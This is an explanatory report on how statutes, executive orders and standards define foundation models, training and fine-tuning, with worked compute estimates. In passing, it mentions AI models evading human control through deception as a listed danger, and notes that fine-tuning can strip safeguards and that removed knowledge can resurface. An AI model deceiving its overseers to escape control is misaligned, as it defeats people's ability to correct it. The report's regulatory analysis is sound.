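# How statutes and standards define fine-tuning, alignment and foundation models

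## How models are trained and changed, and which texts define it

Developers build a modern AI model in stages and keep changing it after release, and lawmakers have begun to attach duties to those stages. The European Union's AI Act, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and a series of US executive orders use terms such as "training", "fine-tuning", "modification" and "foundation model" to set which models they cover and which company is responsible for them. Standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define many of the same terms for engineers. Engineers had used most of these terms loosely for years before these texts were drafted, and the official definitions differ from one another.

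A foundation model is, roughly, a model trained on broad data and usable for, or adaptable to, many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what people intend or value, and people also use the word for how far that work has succeeded. A company might take someone else's foundation model and train it on medical questions, give it access to a library of contracts, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Whether the company acquires legal duties by doing so depends first on what it technically did to the model.

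### Parameters, tokens and the phases of training

A language model is a mathematical function. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what the function computes, and a large model has many billions of them. The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, such as a common word or part of a rare one. For any such sequence, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

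The parameters start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the first large training run, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and scores its prediction of each next token. The score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model its grammar, its factual knowledge and much of its ability to reason. Engineers call the method self-supervised because the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label the data.

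After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Most of what developers call alignment training happens during post-training.

The boundary between the two phases is less distinct than their names suggest. Developers often end pre-training with carefully chosen data, a stage some call mid-training, and no mathematical change marks where one phase ends and the next begins. A hospital group that takes a finished model and continues next-token prediction on its own medical records is repeating the pre-training procedure on less data.

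### Techniques that change the weights

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* is an outside study by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It sorts the techniques by training objective (the signal that measures how well the model did) and algorithm (which of the model's numbers get updated, and how). The two choices are largely independent, so a developer can combine reinforcement learning with a partial update that uses less compute, or plain supervised training with a full update.

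Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as an instruction and a good response to it. The developer trains the model to give the desired output a high probability, using much the same loss as in pre-training. A few thousand good examples can completely change a model's manner.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing pairs of answers. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. In the usual formula, a one-point gap means a 73% chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer. The main model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

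Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons without the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against the model before this training. The calculation is similar to ordinary supervised training, and the model does not have to generate text during training.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the developer picks problems whose solutions a program can test, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers rely on this method to produce models that reason at length before answering. Generating the attempts takes up much of the computation.

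Training on AI feedback replaces the human raters with a model. The developer writes a set of principles, and a model labels which of two answers fits them better. The developer then trains a reward model on those labels, as with human feedback. In a variant, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and the developer uses the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic introduced the approach in 2022 as "constitutional AI".

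Low-rank adapters (LoRA) belong to the other half of the scheme because they concern which numbers change. The developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each large one. The model adds the product of the two thin matrices to the large one. For a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 entries, adapters of rank 16 require training 320,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would update 100 million. The developer can ship the adapters separately as a small file or merge them permanently into the original weights.

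Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is usually more capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how the student may learn from the teacher's full set of probabilities or from its internal representations. Both require close access to the teacher. A developer that can only query the teacher through a paid interface can still collect the teacher's written answers and use them for supervised fine-tuning of the student.

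Weight merging combines two or more models of the same shape, normally derived from one original, by averaging their parameters. It needs no training data and almost no computation. Averaging two models takes about three operations per parameter, less than training one of them on a single token. The merged model can have abilities from each of the models combined.

Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Its basic form involves no training. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered possible measures for each kind of change, and for quantisation they ruled out money, computation and data, leaving only the strength of the quantisation. Pruning is a similar technique that deletes parameters. Both tend to make a model somewhat worse.

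Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to culture a pathogen. A common method raises the model's loss on the unwanted material while keeping it steady on everything else. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. However, what looks like removal is often suppression, and a little further training can bring the knowledge back.

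Pacchiardi and colleagues have the impression, which they did not check with a count, that most altered models are made with only a few of the methods on this long list: supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning with LoRA, distillation, or quantisation.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Much of what users experience as a different model is the same set of weights running with a different system prompt or different filters. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message, for example to set a tone or forbid a subject. Input and output filters are separate programs, often small models, that block a request before it reaches the main model or an answer before it reaches the user. These safeguards sit outside the model, while trained refusals are part of its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusals but not the filters.

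Retrieval supplies a model with documents when it is used. The draft amendment to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), the vocabulary standard of the two main international standards bodies, describes how software converts the user's input into a search, finds relevant text in a file or database, and puts that text into the model's context window (the stretch of tokens it can process at once) next to the prompts. In tool use, the model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as more text. Connecting a model to tools is not fine-tuning, though training it to write such commands well is.

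Steering changes a model's activations, the long list of intermediate numbers that each layer passes on while the model runs. An engineer can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by comparing the activations on polite and rude text, and add a little of it at every step. This changes the output without changing the stored weights.

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify prompting, tools, steering and different ways of sampling tokens as techniques that can improve a model's performance without directly modifying the underlying model. They treat a chatbot's memory of its user in the same way, because remembered facts only alter the input. But they count a model as changed if it updates its own weights from user feedback while in service. The most minor changes, such as a new file format or faster chips that give identical results, affect nothing a user could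 notice.

The distinction between changed and unchanged weights is not clear-cut. Prefix tuning trains extra vectors that sit in front of the input at certain layers and leaves the original parameters unchanged, yet Pacchiardi and colleagues list it as a fine-tuning method because training produced the vectors. Steering that adds the same fixed vector at a layer on every run has the same effect as changing that layer's bias terms, which are parameters, and a fine-tuning method called BitFit trains only bias terms. An engineer can therefore make the same change in the weights file or in the code that runs the model, and the behaviour will be identical. A LoRA adapter can likewise be stored as a separate file or merged into the weights. If a legal definition depends on whether the weights changed, some developers can choose whether they fall under it.

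### FLOP and the example model

Several of the texts classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The common spelling "FLOPS" can mean either a number of operations or FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed, so it is worth checking which meaning applies in a given document.

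For a language model there is a standard estimate of training compute:

C = 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, two to carry the error signal back through the layers and two to find the parameter's correction.

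The worked examples all use one invented model, the example model. It has 100 billion parameters (10^11), and its developer pre-trained it on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13), very roughly eleven trillion English words. Its pre-training compute is

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Ten thousand data-centre chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need about 26 days for this training run. The finished model takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 50 gigabytes when quantised to 4 bits.

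The example model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Many large models instead use a "mixture of experts" design, which processes each token with only a fraction of the parameters. For those models, P has to be the number of parameters active per token. Using the total number overstates the compute, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

The same arithmetic applies to later training. Full fine-tuning of the example model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, 1/15,000 of the compute used to pre-train it. LoRA uses about a third less, 4 × P × D, because the frozen weights need no corrections but the error signal still has to pass through them. Its larger saving is in memory. Running a model without training it takes 2 × P per token. This figure matters for reinforcement learning, where the model generates large amounts of text and trains on only some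 of it, and for distillation, where another model generates the text.

C = 6PD is an estimate that excludes the computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, as well as failed runs and small-scale experiments. The texts differ on which of these operations count toward the total.

### The texts and their legal force

Three of the European texts form a hierarchy. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what others call a foundation model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission also enforces the rules for these models, so a company that departs from its interpretation takes a risk.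 The Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company that signs it can point to it as a way of showing compliance.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order still matters as a source of vocabulary. For example, NIST's guidance on misuse uses the order's term "dual-use foundation model". *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second draft of that guidance five days before the rescission.

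The current federal text on advanced models is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary testing framework with developers, and expressly states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. Officials finalised the framework in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, which indicates that it may be less voluntary in practice than the order describes.

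Another order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (29 September 2026), changes only vocabulary. It directs federal agencies to write "superintelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*, so the new terms in recent federal documents should have the old meanings.

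Standards become binding only when a contract, a regulator or a statute refers to them. The draft amendment to the ISO/IEC vocabulary is not yet a standard, and according to its cover page, it may not be cited as an international standard before publication.

| Text | Issuer and date | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | European Parliament and Council, 13 June 2024 | Binding law throughout the EU | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
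| Guidelines on general-purpose AI models | European Commission, 18 July 2025 | The Commission's reading of the Act; not binding on courts | Published in all 24 official EU languages |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts convened by the Commission, 10 July 2025 | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show compliance | The Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed it on 1 August 2025 |
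| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden, 30 October 2023 | Directed federal agencies, and through them required reports from some developers | No longer in force; President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | White House, 2 June 2026 | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for developers | In force; testing framework final since August 2026, still unpublished on 13 October 2026 |
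| SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | State of California, signed 29 September 2025 | Binding state law with civil penalties | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO and IEC, July 2022 | Voluntary international standard | Published |
| Draft Amendment 1 to ISO/IEC 22989, on generative AI | ISO/IEC, August 2025 | None while in draft | Voting closed on 17 November 2025; listed publication date 17 March 2027 |
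| NIST AI 800-1, on misuse of dual-use foundation models | NIST, second draft, 15 January 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Public draft; comments closed on 15 March 2025 |
| NIST glossaries | NIST; a running computer security glossary and an AI glossary of 2023 | None; reference works | Available online |

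## Deciding whether a model is a foundation model

Most of these texts apply only to models in a basic category, such as "foundation model" or "general-purpose AI model". In the EU, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The power to impose these fines took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

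### The Stanford definition

Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in 2021. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any model that is trained on broad data, generally using self-supervision at scale, and that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks, for example by fine-tuning. Its examples are BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words; GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator; and CLIP, which matches images with descriptions.

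The group wanted a new name because "language model" was too narrow for methods that researchers were already applying to images, protein sequences and molecules. "Pretrained model" described the technique but not its effect on the wider world. The group also rejected "general-purpose model" because it leaves out that these models are unfinished and need adaptation.

EU lawmakers chose the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the EU category as largely synonymous with the technical concept of a foundation model. That is right for the large model behind a chatbot. But the EU and Stanford definitions can give different answers for a raw pre-trained model, or for one that a developer has narrowed to a single task, because the EU definition is about what the model can do and the Stanford definition is about what people can make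 out of it.

### The definitions side by side

The definition in Article 3(63) of the AI Act covers a model that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many downstream systems. It leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Recitals 97 to 99, which are explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, add guidance. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but recitals create no duties themselves.

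Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force, but its definition of "dual-use foundation model" remains in the glossary of NIST's draft guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). California's SB 53, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, defines "foundation model" in three short elements. The ISO/IEC draft amendment has a one-sentence entry with two notes.

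| Text and term | Data | Training method | Size | Range of tasks | Adaptability | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford report: foundation model | Broad | Generally self-supervision at scale | No test | Wide range, after adaptation | Required | No test |
| AI Act, Article 3(63): general-purpose AI model | Large amount, as an example | Self-supervision, as an example | None in the article; recital 98 mentions a billion parameters | Significant generality; competent at a wide range of distinct tasks | Must be suitable for many downstream systems | No test |
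| Commission's indicative test for the same term | No test | No test | More than 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | No test | No test |
| Executive Order 14110 and NIST AI 800-1: dual-use foundation model | Broad | Generally self-supervision | At least tens of billions of parameters | Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Relevant only to danger | High performance at seriously risky tasks, or easy to modify to that point |
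| SB 53: foundation model | Broad | No test | No test | Designed for generality of output | Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | No test |
| ISO/IEC draft: foundation model | Large amount, in a note | Supervised or self-supervised, as typical, in a note | No test | Wide range, in one or more domains | Ready adaptation is enough | No test |

### Data and training method

The Stanford, federal and Californian definitions all require training on broad data, but none defines "broad". This omission hardly matters for a model trained on trillions of tokens of web text, but it could matter for one trained on an enormous collection of a single kind of data, such as protein sequences.

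None of these definitions requires a particular training method. The executive order and the Stanford report qualify self-supervision with "generally", and the AI Act introduces it as an example with "including where". A developer therefore cannot take a model out of any of these categories just by training it in an unusual way.

The note in the ISO/IEC draft describes supervised or self-supervised learning on a large amount of data as the typical way to build a foundation model. It omits reinforcement learning, which Recital 97 of the EU AI Act lists alongside self-supervised and unsupervised learning. The omission makes the note outdated as a description, but it has little effect on which models count as foundation models, because the definition itself concerns only what a model can do or become. A model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning still meets it. The omission would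 cause problems only if a contract or a regulator used the note as a checklist.

Distilled models are harder to classify. A student model trained only on a teacher model's outputs is arguably not self-supervised, because its right answers come from another model. Under recital 98, models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". The provider of a distilled model could argue that the recital does not cover it. That would remove one argument for treating the model as general-purpose, but the model could still meet the definition in Article 3(63), which does not require self-supervision.

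### Size

The phrase "at least tens of billions of parameters" in Executive Order 14110 excludes small models, however capable they are. It is also vague, because many readers would set the minimum at 20 billion and some at 10 billion. The definition does not specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only those active for each token.

Parameter count is a poor guide to ability. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) scored 15 language models on a common scale of cognitive ability. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 3.73. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 3.68, and the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 4.13. The order's definition would have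 included Llama 3.1 and excluded the 7-billion-parameter model, despite their similar scores.

A developer could have exploited this gap by distilling a dangerous model into one with 8 billion parameters. The definition now sets only the scope of voluntary draft guidance, so a developer would no longer avoid any legal duty by doing this. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges in a footnote to the draft that many smaller, specialised models can also be misused to cause harm, and elsewhere describes parameter count as a heuristic with limited precision.

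Under recital 98 of the AI Act, having at least a billion parameters supports a presumption that a model is general, but a smaller model can still qualify as general based on its abilities.

### Range of tasks and adaptability

A model meets the ISO/IEC definition if people can use it for a wide range of tasks or readily adapt it to them. The AI Act requires competent performance. SB 53 requires adaptability and that the model be "designed for generality of output". The design requirement appears to depend on what the developer intended, so a company could say it designed a model for one narrow purpose. But SB 53's duties begin with frontier models, which take more than 10^26 operations to train, and few companies would use that much computation on a narrow product.

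None of the texts specifies how many tasks a model must be able to do, or how well. Under the ISO/IEC draft, variety within one field is enough, because the definition includes the words "in one or more domains". The AI Act leaves this open, so it is unclear whether a model that can do many different things, but only with proteins, has "significant generality".

### Danger

Only the definition in Executive Order 14110 and NIST AI 800-1 makes danger part of the basic category. It gives three examples of seriously risky tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model qualifies if it performs such tasks well or could easily be modified to do so, even if it has safeguards. A developer therefore has to test a model for dangerous abilities to know whether the definition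 applies.

The NIST draft uses "foundation model" throughout as short for "dual-use foundation model". Its meaning there is narrower than the Stanford sense, which includes harmless models.

The EU and California address danger through a separate, more regulated class of models. Comparative research does not always separate danger from the basic definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares legal definitions on six dimensions. Two of them, being advanced and having high potential impact, do not appear in Article 3(63), the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model.

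### The Commission's test of 10^23 FLOP

Article 3(63) contains no number, so a company cannot calculate whether its model meets the definition. The European Commission thought it unfeasible to list the abilities a general-purpose model must have, so it set an "indicative criterion" instead. A model meets the criterion if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Language can be text or audio, and code counts as text. The Commission emphasizes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

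The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is meant to match recital 98, since the Commission considers that amount typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Such a model needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, according to the formula C = 6PD.

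The Commission's examples show that training compute is only loosely related to model size. A language model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, uses 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and exceeds the threshold. Another with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below it. Recital 98 and the Commission's test therefore give opposite results for both models.

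The consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10^23 after concluding that its example models below that figure were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

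A model that meets the criterion still falls outside the category if, exceptionally, it lacks generality or can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to transcribe speech or to generate music from lyrics. Conversely, a model that fails the criterion is still covered if, exceptionally, it has the generality and competence that Article 3(63) requires. The Commission gives no example of such a model, so the makers of small but capable models have little guidance.

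One set of the Commission's examples does not fit the criterion as worded. The Commission reasons that a model for sharpening images meets the criterion because it generates images, but the criterion mentions only images generated from text. The error does not affect the result, because sharpening images is too narrow a task for the model to qualify anyway.

The language requirement has larger consequences in biology. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that ESM3, a family of models that predict protein structures, complete partial sequences and design new proteins, appears to fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models because it does not generate human language. The Commission also lists models of "physical systems" among its out-of-scope examples. Only general-purpose models can be classed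 as having systemic risk, and providers of models in that class must assess dangers such as biological weapons. The researchers judge, subjectively by their own admission, that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier.

Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP of training to the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. That figure cannot be right, because C = 6PD gives only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of this size trained on the 771 billion tokens they report. The higher figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, if its training went through the data a little more than twice. So the small model fails both parts of the Commission's test, and the large one fails only the language part. The correction does not affect their legal argument, because a model that fails either part fails the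 test.

ESM3 could still be classified as a general-purpose AI model. The Commission could apply its exception for models that fail the criterion but are still general, or the EU's Court of Justice could read the definition in Article 3(63) more broadly than the Commission does.

### Measuring generality directly

The Commission may use benchmarks to identify general-purpose models in future. Burden and colleagues worked out how this could be done, though their proposal does not represent the Commission's position. They started from 14 cognitive abilities that earlier researchers had compiled with the help of psychological theories of human intelligence, and kept the four domains they considered most relevant:

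- attention and search: finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and compositional expression: understanding and producing meaningful content
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They accept that a different selection would be defensible.

The ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) method uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows a written rubric to rate how much each question demands of each ability. To measure reasoning at level 3, for example, the evaluators use questions that demand level 3 reasoning, excluding any that demand a higher level of another ability. A wrong answer is then more likely to reflect weak reasoning than, say, poor reading. The tested model's score in a domain is the level at which it answers half the questions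 correctly.

Burden and colleagues would like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in a thousand could solve a level 3 question. This is difficult for the upper levels, because confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a question would take something like 100,000 participants. They suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating.

Before the test, the evaluators decide which tools the model may use and exclude any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. Afterwards, they average the scores or count how many domains reach a set level. For the models in the study, the kind of average made little difference, but the threshold mattered a lot. Eight of the 15 models count as general-purpose at a threshold of 3.5, and only four do at 4.0: OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models distilled from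 R1.

The researchers leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but they describe 4.0 as a good match for regulatory expectations and say it would admit GPT-4o. In their own results, GPT-4o scored 3.90, so a law that used 4.0 would treat it as too narrow to be general-purpose. The law would also exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 380 times the Commission's threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, scored 2.30 and would fail even at 3.0.

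Raw models do even worse. Davinci-002, which OpenAI offered as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models, scored 0.90, although GPT-3 was one of the Stanford group's standard examples of a foundation model. Its lack of post-training is probably part of the reason. The method measures what a model can do in its present form, which fits the wording of the AI Act, but it doesn't measure what others could build from the model. A developer just above the threshold could also manipulate the result by training its model to do slightly worse, so Burden and colleagues recommend controlled test conditions.

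### The example model and two variants

The example model has 100 billion parameters and was pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose its developer also distils it into a student with 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens to match the example model's probabilities. The developer makes a third product by fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens of hospital records until it only writes discharge summaries, whatever the instruction.

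| Text | Example model | Distilled student | One-task version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford report | Yes | Yes | Better described as an adapted model |
| AI Act, Article 3(63) | Yes | Doubtful; depends on its abilities | No, if it has really lost its other abilities |
| Commission's indicative test | Met, at 90 times the threshold | Not met on its own compute | Met, but the exception for narrow models may apply |
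| Executive Order 14110 and NIST AI 800-1 | Only if it is dangerous or easily made so | No, too small | Probably not, since it fits one context |
| SB 53 | Yes, though not a frontier model | Probably | Probably not, since its design is narrow |
| ISO/IEC draft | Yes | Yes, if readily adaptable | Yes, if readily adaptable |

The student's own training takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighth of the Commission's threshold. The example model uses another 4 × 10^23 FLOP to compute the probabilities the student copies, so the result depends on whether the rules count that compute. Recital 98 supports treating the student as general because it has a billion parameters, unless distillation does not count as self-supervision. The test scores in the study by Burden and colleagues suggest the opposite, since a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 2.85 and a Llama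 model with 1 billion scored 1.61. Newer models of that size may do better, so a provider should test its student's abilities rather than rely on its size.

The one-task version has the best chance of falling outside the EU category. It easily meets the compute test because the example model's pre-training counts, so the developer would have to rely on the exception for narrow models. But the narrow models in the European Commission's examples were all trained specifically for their task, and none started out general. The Commission's earlier *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, also warns that a model fine-tuned to be particularly good at one task may still be general. To qualify for the exception, the model must therefore have become bad at nearly everything except discharge summaries.

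Even then, the developer gains nothing if it already sells the example model in the EU. The European Commission treats everything the original provider does after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the one-task version would not be a separate model. If a hospital did the fine-tuning, the rules for downstream modifiers would apply instead. The exception is useful mainly to a developer that sells only the narrow version.

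Such a developer would also have to show that the lost abilities are gone and not just suppressed. If users could soon get the model to write code and translate letters again after the weights were published, the developer would find it hard to argue that the model had never been "capable" of a wide range of tasks.

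## Classifying a step as training, fine-tuning or modification

In everyday speech, a developer that adapts the example model to write discharge summaries has trained it further, fine-tuned it and modified it. Legal texts and standards give these words different meanings, and sometimes leave them undefined. The choice of word can affect whether a training run counts toward a compute total, whether a cloud company must report its customer, and whether a later developer takes on duties.

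### The standards bodies' definitions

The published vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, defines training as determining or improving the parameters of a machine-learning model using training data. It defines retraining as updating a trained model by training it on different data, and continuous learning as incremental training while the system is operating. Its contents list has separate headings for reinforcement learning, transfer learning and retraining, but none for fine-tuning. The contents list from Standards Australia (2023) places continuous learning under retraining.

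Under these definitions, fine-tuning on new data is a form of retraining. So is reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts and their scores are new data. A second pass over the original data would be training but not retraining, though this distinction is probably an accident of drafting and seems unlikely to matter.

The draft amendment, by contrast, seems to treat fine-tuning and retraining as separate activities, since it describes retrieval as a way to give a language model new data without needing to "fine tune or retrain the model" (ISO/IEC, 2025). That sentence refers the reader to a new clause, 5.24, but none of the draft's new definitions covers fine-tuning. The draft may follow the usage of many engineers, who call a repeat of the whole training run on fresher data "retraining" and a lighter update "fine-tuning".

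This could cause trouble in a contract. Suppose a hospital's supplier must repeat its safety tests after any "retraining", as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it. Under the 2022 text, even an afternoon of fine-tuning would require new tests. If the amendment is adopted as now worded, the supplier could argue that fine-tuning is not retraining. The formal definition of retraining would still be the better guide, but the hospital can avoid the argument by writing "any further training" in the contract instead.

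NIST has at least three definitions of fine-tuning, two of which appear under *fine-tuning* in its online computer security glossary. One comes from guidance on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about the people in its data. It defines fine-tuning as a training step that starts from a pre-trained model and adds information specific to a task or domain. The other comes from NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It defines fine-tuning as further training on task-specific data after pre-training, and adds that this is "often a supervised learning task".

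The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines fine-tuning more broadly in NIST AI 800-1, the draft guidance on misuse, as adjusting the parameters of an already trained model by training it on new data. The definition doesn't require supervision or a particular task, though the guidance says developers often use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a task or to "mildly modify" its behaviour.

The word "mildly" fits poorly with the rest of the guidance, because fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals is more than a mild change. In an appendix on safeguards, the Institute warns that customers who can fine-tune a model through a developer's interface may train it on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often. It also recommends training methods that make it harder for later fine-tuning to remove safeguards.

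The same appendix lists refusal training and unlearning as ways to improve "the model's training". Developers usually do both after pre-training, so both are normally fine-tuning under the Institute's definition. Another NIST publication, SP 800-218A on secure software development (2024), lists training and fine-tuning as separate activities. In these documents, "training" sometimes means the whole process and sometimes only the part before fine-tuning. The guidance is voluntary, so this inconsistency creates no gap in anyone's legal duties.

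### The cloud-customer proposal

The Department of Commerce's proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that used their services to train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have had to identify the customer and the training run.

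*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The definition doesn't mention specific techniques, but it covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the model learns from data in both.

A definition this wide is easier for cloud companies to follow than one that treats pre-training and fine-tuning differently, because they can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but often not what the customer is computing. Its drawback is that it has no minimum size. If the example model had counted as a large model of concern, a foreign customer who trained adapters for it on a thousand documents would have been training a large AI model. Whether the cloud company had to report this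 would have depended on technical conditions that the Department planned to set in separate interpretive rules.

Read literally, the definition might cover in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. This uses data and computing power, and the model in some sense learns. But people don't ordinarily call it a training run, and a court probably wouldn't either.

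Reinforcement learning poses a more realistic difficulty. A customer could have the model generate its attempts on American chips and then adjust the weights in another country. The work on American chips would look like ordinary use of a finished model, and the customer could argue that no learning took place there. The better reading is that generating attempts is part of the process by which the model learns, but a cloud company would have had little chance of noticing that the customer was training a model.

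None of this has taken effect. The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and in March 2025 AGORA still listed the rule as proposed. The reporting duty was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The identity checks are based on a separate order from January 2021. The proposal is now mainly useful as an example of how to define training without listing techniques that will go out of date.

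### California and the EU

To decide whether a model is a frontier model under SB 53, a developer adds the computing power used in the first training run to that used in any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" of an earlier foundation model. The statute lists reinforcement learning separately from fine-tuning, though most engineers would class it as a type of fine-tuning. This doesn't affect the result, because both count toward the same total.

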